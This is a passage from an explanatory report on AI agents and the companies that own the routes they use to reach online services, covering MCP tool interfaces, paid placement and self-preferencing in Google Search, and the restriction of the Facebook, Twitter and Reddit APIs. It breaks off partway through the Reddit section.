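# How agent-facing interfaces could change who controls information and access online

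## How AI agents reach online services, and what the owner of a route can do

An AI agent is a language model that takes actions for a user, such as searching, filling in forms or paying. Most of these actions happen inside services that other companies own, including shops, banks, booking sites and messaging apps. An agent can enter them through the pages and apps that people use, or through an interface built for programs. Both routes have an owner, who can block the agent, charge for access or influence what the agent picks. The more people search and buy through agents, the more these powers affect which shops get customers, what the customers pay and whose agents work.

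An agent carries out a request that a chatbot would only answer. *China's Agentic AI Controversy* (Sacks, 2026) gives the example of a user who wants a weekend of good theatre and cheap food in Beijing. A chatbot would return an itinerary, while an agent would book the tables, buy the tickets and put both in the calendar. *AI Agents and the Progressive Intermediation Between Users and Online Services* (Rondina, Vetrò and colleagues, 2026) places between the two the answer engine, which looks things up on the live web and writes a summary but does nothing further.

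Agents that carry out tasks reached a mass market in the autumn of 2026. Meta released one called Muse in the United States on 8 September, and within a month and a half more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up accounts, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026). OpenAI launched its own agents, called Dots, in the same month for subscribers paying $100 a month. On 2 December it opened them to $20 subscribers and to users in Europe, according to Forlini's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026). Dots can browse, send email and make purchases through accounts the user connects. The Muse figure counts accounts, so it doesn't show how much of their shopping people hand over to the agent.

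### Pages made for people, interfaces made for programs

In screen-driving, an agent uses an ordinary page or app by reading the screen and simulating clicks or taps. *Build the web for agents, not agents for the web* (Lù, Kamath and colleagues, 2025) formalizes this process as a loop. The user gives an instruction, and the agent receives an observation of the page. The agent then chooses an action, such as clicking or typing text, based on the instruction and everything it has observed and done so far. A browser-control program performs the action and returns the changed page as the next observation. Each observation can be a screenshot, the page's underlying code, or both. A screenshot misses whatever the page hides, such as the items in a closed menu, while the code contains nearly everything but also includes a lot that is only needed to display the page.

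A structured route is an interface with named actions and data fields. The familiar kind is the application programming interface (API), a documented way for one program to request data or actions from another. Normally a developer reads the documentation and writes code to fit it. With the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024, the language model does much of that work instead.

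Under the specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the agent's software first sends a request named `tools/list`, and the service's server replies with the tools it offers. Each tool has a name, a description in ordinary language and a schema of the inputs it accepts. A shop's search tool might look like this:

```json
{
  "name": "search_products",
  "description": "Search the catalogue by keyword and maximum price",
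  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "query": { "type": "string" },
      "max_price": { "type": "number" }
    },
    "required": ["query"]
  }
}
```

The model reads the description, judges that the tool fits the request and fills in the inputs. The software then sends `tools/call` with the tool's name and the values "kettle" and 40, and the server returns text or a record with labelled fields. MCP's term for this is "model-controlled", meaning that the model finds and uses tools on its own, based on the context and the user's prompt. The standard recommends, but does not require, that a person always be able to refuse a call, and developers can design the approval step as they like. The Model Context Protocol project (2026) reported close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main software kits in July 2026. Downloads measure developer activity and only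 loosely indicate public use.

Other structured routes cover smaller parts of the job. A site owner can publish a file named llms.txt that summarises the site for language models, and thousands now do, according to the August 2026 revision of llms.txt (2024). Site tools work inside the browser. With WebMCP, a proposed standard that Google is testing in Chrome, a page gives the agent a list of named and described actions (InfoQ, 2026). Checkout standards cover the sale. Under one of them, the Universal Commerce Protocol, a shop publishes a profile of the purchase steps it supports and the addresses that handle them, according to specification.website's *Agent Readiness*.

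### Buying a kettle by each route

Suppose a user asks Muse for a kettle under 40 dollars. Muse has two routes to a shop. The trade publication PPC Land reported that the entrepreneur Juozas Kaziukėnas inspected Muse's code on the day of its release and found a browser mode that fills in whatever form a shop presents. He also found modes that exchange structured data with shops that run on Shopify's software or take payment through Stripe.

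In browser mode, the agent opens a browser on a machine in Meta's cloud and goes to a search engine or straight to a shop. It types "kettle" into the search box and gets a page made for human customers. The shop decides which kettles come first, which are labelled "sponsored" and how prominently the delivery charge appears. Meta's software determines whether the model receives the page as a picture, as code or as both. The user can watch the browser as it works, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). The user can also run the same search later, although a shop that tailors results to each visitor may return a different list. The agent then picks a kettle, clicks the basket button and fills in the checkout form, where the shop sets defaults such as the delivery speed or a pre-ticked extended warranty.

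On the structured route, Meta decides which catalogues the agent can query before the search begins. Kaziukėnas found that Muse can take products from Shopify's catalogue, which he judged exact, whereas browsing is slow and fragile but works almost anywhere. As MCP calls, the rest of the purchase would begin with the agent requesting the list of tools. The server may offer different tools to different callers, depending on the authorisation they present. The agent would then call the search tool and get back perhaps ten records. The catalogue's owner decides which records to return, their order and their fields. If there is no field for delivery cost or customer complaints, the model chooses without that information. Another call would create a basket and return an identifier, and a further call would add the kettle under that identifier. Afterwards, the user may have no page to reopen, only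 whatever log of the calls the agent provider keeps and shows.

Payment is much the same on both routes. According to Stripe, whose wallet Link handles the transaction, the user approves the total in the chat and Muse never receives the underlying card details. A shop that accepts Link gets the user's saved payment method, and any other shop gets a single-use virtual card limited to that purchase. Afterwards the user can confirm the seller, the item and the price from the receipt and Muse's activity log, but neither would show a better kettle at 30 dollars if its listing never reached the agent.

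### The case for interfaces built for agents

Lù and colleagues argue that web pages suit people and APIs suit developers, but agents need their own interface, which they call an agentic web interface. One reason is cost. The code of a large web page can exceed a million tokens, the fragments of text by which model providers bill. At 2 dollars per million tokens, a 20-step task that feeds a million-token page to the model at every step costs 20 × 2 = 40 dollars, the whole budget for the kettle. That is at the high end of the range, since screenshots use far fewer tokens. The price of a given task is also falling. Forlini reported that OpenAI puts the cost of its newer model, GPT-6.2 Sol, at about a seventh of GPT-6 Astra's on harder everyday tasks. An agent could avoid reading the page's code by using an ordinary API, but APIs usually offer fewer actions than the page and often limit how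 frequently a program may call them, so the agent ends up using the page anyway.

Declared tools can also reduce errors. *Building an open Agentic Internet*, an essay by Galilee, Papper and Galloni for the network company Cloudflare, gives the example of a to-do list. Without a declared tool, the agent has to read the page's code, guess which button means "Add", simulate a click and rely on nothing on the page having moved. A declared tool removes the need to guess. It can also make mistakes easier to fix. If an agent asks for a flight on a date that has passed, an MCP server can return a message naming the problem, and the model can try again with a new date.

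The third part concerns permissions. An interface for agents could withhold the user's card number from the agent, require the user's confirmation before the agent deletes an account, and allow it more actions than the API does but fewer than a person can take. It could also queue agents so that their traffic does not slow the site for human visitors. MCP supplies only some of this, since each service still defines its own tools. For example, to fetch a file, one code-hosting site's MCP server requires the project's owner and name, while another's requires a project number. Lù and colleagues want the actions to be the same on every site. That would make it easier for agents to switch shops, which may give a large shop a reason to prefer its own tools.

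*Build the web for agents, not agents for the web* is a position paper with no prototype or measurements, so the gain in reliability is an inference from the known weaknesses of screen-driving. Safer permissions also do not depend entirely on websites. Meta runs a separate program, Sentinel, that checks each action Muse proposes and allows it, blocks it or refers it to the user. A user can also let the agent read an account without letting it write. Meta's executives told Axios that the company asks for approval only at the more sensitive steps because people who have to approve every small action start to do it by reflex.

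The proposal's protections limit what an agent receives and what it may do, and the website's own developers would set those limits. An agent cannot tell whether the developers left out a field for security or to hide a cheaper product.

### Gating, charging and steering

Several companies can be involved when a user asks an agent to buy a kettle. The service owner, here the shop, owns the site, app or data the agent needs to use. A network company such as Cloudflare sits between visitors and the site and can filter traffic for the owner. A tool directory lists tools from many suppliers, who write their own descriptions, and an agent picks from the list. The agent provider, such as Meta or OpenAI, supplies the agent, writes its standing instructions and decides which services to connect. The user sees the conversation, the approval requests and the log. One company can hold several of these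 positions. Meta, for example, provides Muse and owns WhatsApp, where people can talk to it.

Rondina and colleagues argue that agents are a new layer of intermediaries on the internet, bringing new concentrations of power and a new opacity. They acknowledge that most of the evidence so far comes from chatbots and answer engines, because agents that carry out tasks are still at an early stage.

Gating means deciding which agents may use a service. Axios reported that Resy, a restaurant booking service, has made clear it will delete the accounts of people who use automated agents. An owner can also gate by not building a route for agents. The Chinese booking service Meituan did not support MCP as of March 2026, and Sacks points out that this makes it harder for an agent to book a trip. Gating is crude on pages made for people, because a shop has trouble telling a customer's agent from a spam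 bot. A structured route lets the owner admit callers one by one. PPC Land quoted Manil Uppal, who works on commerce tools for agents, as saying that an agent on Shopify needs approval from Shopify and then from each merchant's own system. Uppal thinks this reserves access in practice for the largest platforms.

The owner of a route can charge agents, their providers or the listed sellers for access or for sales. Galilee and colleagues imagine a recipe site that never made a profit from advertising but now charges agents a fraction of a cent per page. The owner can instead charge sellers a commission on each sale. Muse carries no advertising, but Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, told Axios that the company is exploring commerce as another source of revenue.

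Steering means influencing what an agent finds or chooses through ranking, wording, defaults or instructions. A shop that makes its own kettles could put them at the top of every search and describe them more fully than rival brands. An agent provider could steer its agent with a standing instruction to try certain shops first.

Of these powers, steering is the hardest for a user to notice. Gating makes the task fail, and the user finds out. A charge appears in somebody's accounts, although the buyer may well not notice a commission included in the kettle's price. With steering, the task still succeeds, and the user gets a working kettle for 38 dollars. To suspect anything, the user would need to know which kettles the agent never received, or which one it would have picked if the same ten had been listed in another order. The Model Context Protocol specification recommends that the agent's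 software show which tools are available, display the inputs before a call, ask for confirmation and keep a log, but none of these safeguards stops a server from ranking its own product first or reveals that it has done so. The agent provider can detect steering more easily because it can repeat a search many times and compare the results, but it may be earning a share of the sale.

Personal agents have been on the mass market for only a few months, which is too short to show how the owner of a route behaves once users depend on it. The cases therefore begin with older routes: Google's search results, the interfaces that Facebook, Twitter, Reddit and Bing opened to outside programs and later closed or charged for, and bank data, where the law gave a right to an interface but its price was disputed. The next cases are current conflicts over AI agents and assistants, involving Amazon, WhatsApp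 and a Chinese phone agent. Two more cover other kinds of company, with Cloudflare as a network company and advertising inside assistants as a case about agent providers. The last cases are experiments, because steering leaves so little trace in public records that researchers have to stage it. They change the order or wording of the options, hold the rest fixed, and count what the agents pick.

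## Google Search: ranking, paid placement and favouring one's own services

Google began as a research prototype at Stanford University, and its founders, Sergey Brin and Larry Page, distrusted the way other search engines made money. Their 1998 paper, *The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine*, described the prototype, which covered at least 24 million web pages. In an appendix on advertising, they noted that a search for "cellular phone" returned, near the top, a study of how phones distract drivers. A search company that took money from phone companies would struggle to justify that result to them. Brin and Page therefore expected engines funded by advertising to be "inherently biased towards the advertisers and away from the needs of the consumers".

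They worried most about bias that users could not see. One engine of the time, OpenText, was reportedly selling companies the top place for particular searches. An engine could also slightly raise the scores of friendly companies and slightly lower those of competitors, which outsiders would find very hard to detect. Google started selling text advertisements in 2000.

### Labels for paid results

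The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, addressed paid search results in 2002 after a complaint from the consumer group Commercial Alert. According to Mondaq's summary of the reply, FTC staff warned that search engines could deceive people unless clear and conspicuous disclosures distinguished sponsored results from unpaid ones. The staff also distinguished paid placement, in which a website buys a higher position, from paid inclusion, in which it buys a place in the engine's index with no promise about rank.

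Many engines complied at first, but the labels then became harder to see as the coloured shading behind advertisements grew fainter. Truth in Advertising cited a 2012 survey by the marketing site SEObook in which nearly half of searchers did not recognise the top advertisements as ads. In June 2013 the FTC wrote to seven general search engines and 17 that specialised in shopping, travel or local business. It counted any result that ranked higher even partly because of payment as advertising (Engle, 2013). eWeek reported that the label had to be explicit, large enough to notice and close to the result it described.

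According to the Benton Institute, the guidance applied to any future form of search. Engle asked for assistants that read results aloud to include a disclosure that people could hear and understand. In these letters, staff explained an existing ban on deception and created no new offence. They also assumed that a person would see or hear each result when choosing.

### Google's shopping box and its rivals

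A label shows users that an outsider has paid for a placement. When a search engine's owner puts its own service at the top, no outsider has to pay, and the page may carry no label. Favouring one's own products over rivals' on a platform one runs is called self-preferencing. The European Commission, which enforces EU competition law, spent almost seven years investigating one example.

Comparison shopping sites gather offers for the same product from many online shops. Google entered the European market in 2004 with a service called Froogle, which did badly. Google wrote in an internal document in 2006 that "Froogle simply doesn't work". The Commission found that from 2008 Google began to put results from its own service in a box with pictures and prices, at or near the top of the search page. Rival services could appear only as ordinary text links. Google's ranking software pushed many of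 these down, and even the highest-placed rival appeared on average on page four. One of its filters, Panda, demoted sites with little original content. Comparison sites were prone to demotion because they mostly repeat what shops supply. Google's service did the same, but Google did not apply the filter to it.

Few people look past the first page of results. The ten ordinary results on that page drew about 95% of clicks on ordinary results, and the first result on page two drew about 1%. When the top result moved down to third place, its clicks fell by about half, although the page it linked to was the same. Quality could still explain some of the gap between the first and second pages, since better pages ought to rank higher.

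The Commission also found that visits to Google's comparison service grew 45-fold in the United Kingdom and 35-fold in Germany after the practice began there. Traffic to some rivals fell suddenly after demotions, by 85% in the United Kingdom, up to 92% in Germany and 80% in France. These losses are better evidence of the effect of ranking than Google's growth, since online shopping was expanding anyway and traffic to a service with few visitors can multiply quickly. A site rarely loses most of its visitors suddenly for reasons unrelated to a ranking change.

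In June 2017 the Commission fined Google €2.42 billion and ordered it to treat rival comparison services the same as its own. Google kept the box but opened it to rivals through an auction for paid places, in which its own service also had to bid.

Google argued that the box was an improvement because people who search for a product usually want a link straight to it, rather than to a second site where they must search again. It also said that the Commission had underestimated competition from Amazon and eBay, which many shoppers use to compare prices. Finally, it argued that the Commission was in effect forcing it to share a facility, which EU law requires only where rivals cannot do without the facility.

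The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, rejected Google's appeal on 10 September 2024. In response to the legal argument, the judges noted that Google already let comparison sites into its results, and that the complaint was about unequal treatment there. The conduct was illegal because of the circumstances, including Google's dominance in general search, rivals' reliance on traffic they could not replace elsewhere, and the combination of a prominent box for Google's own service with the demotion of its rivals. The court did not hold that a dominant company breaks the law whenever it favours its own product.

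The US FTC had investigated much the same conduct, but closed its search-bias inquiry by a unanimous vote in January 2013. The commissioners concluded that Google had changed its results mainly to improve them, and that harm to competitors was incidental. In an internal 2012 report, later leaked to the *Wall Street Journal*, FTC staff described the question as close but advised against suing over Google's favouring of its own services. They recommended suing over other practices, such as the copying of rivals' content.

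Both authorities had a reasonable case, because a box with prices can save a shopper time and still take visitors from a better comparison site. The FTC gave weight to Google's reasons for changing the page, and the European Commission to whether Google applied the same rules to its own services. A user can't judge Google's reasons or its consistency from one page of results.

### From one case to a general rule

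The Digital Markets Act (DMA), an EU law for the largest platforms, bans companies that the European Commission designates as gatekeepers from ranking their own services more favourably than similar services from others. This ban removed much of the need to argue each case from its circumstances. On 23 July 2026, the Commission fined Google €460 million for breaking the rule on its search page (European Commission, *Commission fines Google €890 million for breaches of the Digital Markets Act*, 2026). The rest of the €890 million concerned Google's app store.

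Beyond shopping, the European Commission's *Case DMA.100193* (2026) lists flights, trains, lodging, local places, translation, sports results and games among the services that Google favoured. PPC Land counted nine services in the full decision, including a browser-based solitaire game. A year earlier, Google had complained that it could not tell what would satisfy the Commission. Google (2025) said it had made more than 40 submissions on possible solutions and held over 300 meetings with industry. By the time of the fine, it was testing new designs, which the Commission called substantial progress.

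The decision leaves open what equal treatment means when Google writes the answer itself. AI Overviews are Google's software-written summaries above the links, and AI Mode replaces the list of links with a conversation. Google has proposed ways to apply the ruling to both, and talks continue. A regulator can compare the size and position of two boxes on a page, but can't make that comparison when a paragraph recommends one hotel, because it may not mention the rivals.

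### Paying to be the default

Google also pays Apple, other browser companies, phone makers and mobile networks a share of its advertising revenue to be the default search engine on their products. For example, Apple's browser, Safari, sends questions typed into the address bar to Google unless the user has changed a setting. Google paid these companies $26.3 billion in 2021, and Apple alone received about $20 billion in 2022.

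The US Justice Department and a group of states sued Google, and in August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that it had illegally maintained monopolies in general search and in the text advertising beside it. Google's contracts to be the default search engine covered about half of all American searches. Mehta found that the contracts mattered because each query and click helps a search engine learn which results people want. Google received nine times as many queries a day as all its rivals combined, and 19 times as many on mobile devices. A rival without the defaults could not collect enough data to catch up.

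Google argued that it won the defaults because its search engine was better. Apple executive Eddy Cue supported this, testifying that no price Microsoft could offer would persuade Apple to switch to Bing. Mehta accepted that Google's engine was the best available, but not that quality was the whole explanation. He cited a 2020 internal Google study indicating that the company would keep its search revenue even if it made its results significantly worse. The Court of Justice of the European Union reached a similar conclusion about phones on 2 July 2026, when it upheld a fine of about €4.1 billion over terms that required phone makers to pre-install Google's apps (*Google Android*, 2026).

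Mehta set out remedies in September 2025. Google kept its Chrome browser and can keep paying for default placement, but those deals can no longer be exclusive, including deals for its Gemini assistant. In December 2025 Mehta limited default contracts to one year. He was reluctant to ban the payments altogether because smaller browser companies depend on them, and because AI companies had become Google's best-funded challengers in decades.

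Access to Google's data and search results is more useful to those companies. Mehta ordered Google to give "qualified competitors" a one-time copy of parts of its search index, along with some of the user behaviour records it uses to rank results. Google doesn't have to share its advertising data. It must also syndicate its search results to these competitors for five years, which means they can send users' queries to Google and use the results in their own products. To qualify, a company must meet security standards and show a plan to compete in search. Companies that make AI assistants can qualify.

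Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, testified in 2025 that OpenAI had asked for access to Google's search interface the year before and that Google, which has a competing assistant, had refused. This was a direct form of gating. ChatGPT was relying on Bing at the time, and Microsoft closed Bing's public search interface to outside developers in August 2025.

The verdict and remedies could still change on appeal. Google argues that competition on the merits never breaks antitrust law, according to MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026). The enforcers want the appeals court to uphold the verdict but also ban Google from paying to be the default search engine. Without a ban, the states say, Google stays "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct" (quoted in Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To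 Be Default*). The two sides jointly asked for a hearing as early as 9 December 2026, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*. They are still disputing in the trial court how to carry out the remedies. Critics think even full compliance would change little. In *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper*, Vaheesan (2026) objects that judges ruled against Google in this case and a separate one over advertising technology, but left its means of dominance in place. Vaheesan works at the Open Markets Institute, which filed briefs supporting the government in both cases.

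### Europe's order to share search data

The EU has faced the same problem under the DMA, which has required Google since March 2024 to share anonymised search data with other engines on fair terms. Google offered a quarterly dataset whose contents were on average four and a half months old. Rijo (2026), in *Google loses fight to strip 90%+ of unique queries*, explains that, to protect privacy, Google included a query only if at least 30 signed-in users worldwide had typed exactly the same words within 13 months. A query like "quiet gooseneck kettle for induction hob under 40 euros" would probably be excluded, and small engines have the most trouble with such searches. The filter removed between 90 and 100% of unique queries. Google also refused to share the data with AI chatbots, and hardly any company took up the offer.

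The European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* sets out the terms of a binding order, issued on 16 July 2026, on what data Google must share. AI chatbots with a search function now qualify to receive the data. An applicant needs at least 50,000 monthly users in the EU and either two years of operation there or, if it is newer, more than €50 million in investment. Google must supply queries, the results that users saw, the position of each result and what users did with it. The data may be as little as seven days old, and each recipient can receive it for up to five years.

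The privacy method also changes. Google first removes names, device addresses and exact times, so that nobody can easily link two searches to one person. It then removes queries that are very long or contain rare terms, such as full names or passwords. Finally, it groups users by location, device and language, and each group must contain at least 1,000 people. Recipients must pass an independent audit before they receive any data, and again every year.

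Price was the other obstacle, because Google wanted to charge based on the data's value. The order ties the price to the extra cost of preparing and delivering the data, plus a limited return on capital. It allows a further margin only in exceptional cases, such as when the recipient is very large. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Comments on the Proposed Measures for Google Search Data Sharing* (2026) supported the general approach, saying it should help with the barrier of scale that Mehta had also identified.

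In the Associated Press' *EU forces Google to share search data and open Android* (2026), Google's president of global affairs, Kent Walker, said the order would send private searches to unfamiliar companies without adequate anonymisation or users' consent. Google asked the EU's General Court on 29 September to suspend the order, according to The News International's *Google challenges EU ruling that could open its search services to rivals* (2026). Sharing must start in January 2027 unless the court agrees. The privacy worry is serious, because people search for things they would tell nobody. It is also convenient for Google, whose earlier safeguard protected users and kept rivals from getting anything useful.

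The European order gives an AI company less immediate help than the American one. A chatbot provider would receive records of past searches to build its own search engine, but no live answers to its users' questions. It would not be allowed to use the records to train a general-purpose model or to systematically copy Google's results. The removal of long queries may also hurt assistants in particular, because people tend to give them longer queries, often in whole sentences, than they give search engines.

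### Experiments on biased rankings

The court cases measured clicks and traffic. *The search engine manipulation effect (SEME) and its possible impact on the outcomes of elections* (2015), by Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson, reports five experiments on whether the order of results can also change what people think. The participants were 4,556 undecided voters in the United States and India.

Most of the Americans judged an election they knew little about, the 2010 contest for Australian prime minister between Julia Gillard and Tony Abbott. They read short descriptions of the candidates and said whom they would vote for. Then they spent up to 15 minutes on a mock search engine with 30 results that linked to real web pages. The results were the same for everyone, but the order differed. One group had the pages favouring Gillard first, another had those favouring Abbott first, and a third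 had a mixture. After searching, the participants said again whom they would vote for.

Epstein and Robertson calculated the effect from the two groups with biased rankings, as the percentage rise in the number of people who supported the favoured candidate:

(supporters after − supporters before) ÷ supporters before

In the three laboratory experiments, with 102 people each, the number of people leaning towards the favoured candidate rose by between 37 and 63%. In an online experiment with 2,100 Americans, it rose by 37%. This is a relative increase, so if 50 out of 100 people had leaned towards the candidate before searching, about 68 or 69 would have done so afterwards, a large shift of 18 or 19 percentage points. In the fifth experiment, held in India during the 2014 election, the rise was about 11% among 2,150 voters who knew the candidates and were surrounded by campaign news.

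Few participants noticed the bias. In the first experiment, about a quarter of those shown biased rankings showed any awareness of it. When the researchers moved one page that favoured the other candidate up to third place, nobody did, and the effect was still 37%. In the large online experiment, about 9% noticed, and they shifted at least as much as the rest. These figures may understate awareness, because the researchers only asked whether anything about the results had bothered people, then looked for mentions of bias in the answers.

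The study shows that a ranking could influence undecided people. It contains no evidence that Google has ever ranked results to favour a candidate, and Google denies doing so. The laboratory voters had one source of information and no stake in the outcome. Real voters also hear from friends, newspapers and campaigns over many months, and the smaller effect in India suggests that these other sources weaken a ranking's influence.

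Later studies disagree about how much ranking matters. Epstein, Robertson and two colleagues repeated the online experiment in *Suppressing the Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME)* (2017) and found a rise of 39%, almost the same as before. A warning that the ranking was biased cut it to 22%, and a more detailed warning to 14%. People who saw a warning spent more time on lower results. Only a ranking that alternated between the candidates removed the effect. In *This Is Not What We Ordered* (2021), Draws, Tintarev and colleagues registered their plan in advance, used five debated topics and balanced the set of results as a whole. They found that changing the order made no difference to how far people's attitudes moved. Their further analysis suggested that people adopt whichever view is more common among the pages they open. If so, a biased ranking works only if it changes what people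 read, which it can easily do when the list is long and time is short.

### What changes when an agent reads the results

If a search returns ten kettles, an agent can read all ten listings and compare their prices in seconds, so the steep fall in clicks from first place to third seen with people need not recur. Language models may have an order bias of their own, which experimenters have tested directly. An agent that asks for only ten results will also miss a comparison site on page four, as a person would.

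Labels on paid results work less well with agents. The FTC wanted the word "advertisement" close to the result, where the shopper would see it, but an agent may read the word and leave it out of its recommendation. A structured interface could handle this better than a page, because its owner could mark payment in a separate data field. The agent provider could then show that information to the user or exclude paid results altogether, provided the owner fills in the field honestly.

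Defaults matter with agents much as they do with search, but users may have less control over them. A person can change the default search engine in Safari, whereas an agent's provider picks the search engine or catalogue it uses and may offer no setting to change it. Google can be both the provider making that choice and the search engine chosen, since it owns an assistant and a search engine. It is now also adding its own checkout standard and advertising in AI answers.

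Steering by agents would also be harder to prove. For its shopping case, the Commission obtained data on about 1.7 billion searches from Google, and rivals could see their own traffic collapse. A shop that drops out of an agent's shortlist may notice only that sales are down. Users would also find it harder to avoid the bias. Epstein and Robertson's volunteers mostly missed it even though they could see the full list of results, but those who received a warning could scroll down and read something else, which users can't do if their agent has already made the purchase.

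## Facebook, Twitter, Reddit and Bing: open interfaces that were closed or priced

Facebook, Twitter, Reddit and Microsoft's search engine Bing each ran an API that outside developers could use freely or cheaply. Each company later restricted its API, closed it or raised the price, after developers had built businesses on it. An agent provider whose agent depends on a shop's catalogue or a search index faces much the same risk, although its agent may be able to use the ordinary web page instead.

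### Facebook

Facebook launched its developer platform in 2007, at first for games and tools that ran inside its own site. In 2010 it added APIs for separate apps and websites. One of these, Find Friends, let a chess app show a new player which Facebook friends already used it and invite the others. Facebook gained from this too. By July 2012 people were sharing nearly a billion items a day to Facebook from outside apps and sites, according to the FTC allegations in the US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2021).

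In 2012 Facebook banned developers from exporting user data to a competing social network without permission. In 2013 it extended the ban to any product that "replicates a core Facebook product or service".

Facebook cut off access for Vine, a short-video app owned by Twitter, within hours of its launch in January 2013. According to Connecticut Public (2018), Facebook vice president Justin Osofsky noted in an email that Vine's users could find their Facebook friends on the app, and proposed to end that access unless anyone objected. Mark Zuckerberg replied, "Yup, go for it." Facebook blocked several messaging apps that August and a local social network called Circle in December. The FTC alleged that Circle had been gaining 600,000 to 800,000 users a day and that this fell to nearly zero, which would mean that almost all of its growth had come through Facebook.

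In April 2014, Facebook announced a separate privacy change. Apps would lose most of the data they could collect about users' friends, and existing apps had a year to adapt. Before the change, a person who installed an app could give it information about friends who hadn't installed it. About 270,000 people installed one personality quiz, and its developer passed data on as many as 87 million users to Cambridge Analytica, a firm that worked for Donald Trump's 2016 campaign. The scandal broke in 2018, so it can't have prompted the change, but it shows that letting apps collect friends' data put users' privacy at risk.

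Some companies kept more access than others. A British parliamentary committee published internal Facebook documents in December 2018. TechSpot's *Facebook denies UK allegations after Six4Three document dump* named Lyft and Netflix among the favoured partners. The committee's chairman, Damian Collins, wrote that it was unclear whether users had consented or how Facebook had chosen the companies. According to VentureBeat (2018), Facebook replied that it had sometimes let developers see a list of a user's friends, which it said was different from the friends' own data.

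The documents also record discussions about linking access to revenue. One memo described a few developers to whom Facebook would not give access at any price, because they wanted to build their own ecosystem to Facebook's detriment. The papers came from Six4Three, an app company that was suing Facebook. ITPro's *Published Facebook documents expose data sharing agreements, Android firmware exploits* quotes Facebook as saying that somebody had leaked them selectively. Even if the leak left out context, the Vine decision doesn't look like a privacy measure. Facebook dropped its rule against copying core functions in the month the documents came out.

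The FTC sued Facebook in December 2020, and Judge James Boasberg dismissed its first complaint in June 2021. Under US law, even a monopolist may generally refuse to deal with rivals, including to keep them out. Boasberg reasoned that companies would invest less if they had to share the results, that judges are bad at setting the terms of sharing, and that forced cooperation can help rivals collude. Under a narrow exception, a monopolist can be liable if it ends an existing, presumably profitable arrangement with a rival while still dealing with others, and gives up short-term profit for no conceivable reason except to drive the rival out.

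Vine failed this test because it had never had access before Facebook refused to grant it. Some of the other apps might have passed, but Facebook had blocked them all in 2013, and the statute the FTC sued under covers only ongoing or imminent violations. The FTC filed a new complaint, and the rest of the case, about the purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp, went to trial. In November 2025 Boasberg ruled that the agency had not shown a monopoly, partly because Facebook's apps compete with TikTok and YouTube, according to Tech Policy Press. The FTC appealed in January 2026. Boasberg's rulings left open whether cutting off an app like Circle was illegal.

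Under the doctrine, a shop that has never opened an interface to agents is safer from this kind of claim than one that opened an interface and later reversed that decision. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise against opening one.

### Twitter

Most early Twitter users could read and post tweets through independently developed clients, such as Tweetbot and Echofon, without visiting Twitter's own site. In August 2012, Twitter announced that a client would need permission to exceed 100,000 user tokens, the credentials an app holds for the people who log in through it (Twitter, 2012). A client already over the limit could double its user count but then had to stop adding users. Other kinds of app could reach a million tokens before their developers had to talk to Twitter.

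Twitter wanted users to have a consistent experience, and it wanted to know who was calling its API, since many anonymous programs were pulling data at very high rates. The same announcement addressed the second problem by requiring every program to identify itself. The user cap applied to apps that had identified themselves and followed the rules. Twitter published a chart of the kinds of apps it wanted more of, mainly business tools and analytics, and said it wanted to limit traditional clients. It did not mention advertising, but people reading tweets in someone else's app were not looking at the pages where Twitter sold ads.

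Tweetro, a client for Windows 8, reached the cap within three months. When its developer, Atta Elayyan, asked for more tokens, Twitter replied that it discouraged apps "that replicate our core user experience". *What happens when a Twitter client hits the token limit* (2012) reproduces the message. Twitter had given developers the same guidance nearly 18 months before the cap.

Elon Musk bought Twitter, now called X, in October 2022. The company shut out the remaining clients in January 2023 and then ended free use of the API. Musk said ending free use would stop automated spam, but Fortune (2023) pointed out that it also hindered accounts that post automatic warnings of natural disasters and extreme weather. A new $5,000-a-month plan was too expensive for most developers and for academics who studied the site, according to Michigan Public (2023).

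X has since moved to charging by use. In February 2026 it ended the free plan for everyone except public-utility apps and gave the other active users a one-time $10 voucher, according to Roboin's *X shifts API to Pay-Per-Use; free plan effectively discontinued* (2026). TweetScout's *Why the X (Twitter) API Is So Expensive* puts the price at half a cent for each post read, so the voucher covers 2,000 posts. At that rate, a hobby project that reads 10,000 posts a month costs $50, a quarter of the old $200 Basic plan's price, and one that reads a million costs $5,000, the same as the old Pro plan. X moved the last Basic subscribers to the new system from June 2026 and the last Pro subscribers from September, according to Blotato.

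An AI agent with many users soon reaches the limits of X's pay-per-use plan. X caps the plan at 3 million posts a month, or $15,000 at TweetScout's price, and anyone who needs more must take an Enterprise plan. Under X's terms, the self-serve option is meant for hobbyists, prototypes and apps with few users, according to *X replaces its $200 entry-level API plan with a pay-per-use model* (Duong, 2026). A developer whose app succeeds therefore still has to negotiate with X, as developers did in 2012.

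X charges a lower rate, a tenth of a cent, when people fetch their own posts, bookmarks or followers, but only if they also own the developer app making the request. An agent that fetches a customer's bookmarks through its provider's app would not qualify. X also gives API customers credits worth up to 20% of what they spend on the API. The credits are for use at its sister company xAI, which makes the Grok assistant, so a rival agent provider can use them only by running xAI's models.

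### Reddit

Reddit's API had been free for about 15 years when the company announced in April 2023 that heavy users would have to pay. Volunteer moderators relied on tools built with the API, and many readers preferred independent apps such as Apollo, an iPhone client by Christian Selig. Reddit set the price at 24 cents per 1,000 calls; a call might load a page of comments or register a vote.

Apollo was making about 7 billion calls a month, so its bill would have been:

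7,000,000,000 ÷ 1,000 × $0.24 = $1.68 million a month

$1.68 million × 12 = about $20.2 million a year

Selig said the average user made 344 calls a day. At that rate, 30 days of use is 10,320 calls, which would cost about $2.48, more than twice the monthly price he gave for an Apollo subscription. Apple also took a share of each subscription. Apollo could have raised its price, but many subscribers had already paid for a year, and Selig had only about a month between learning the rate and the first charges.

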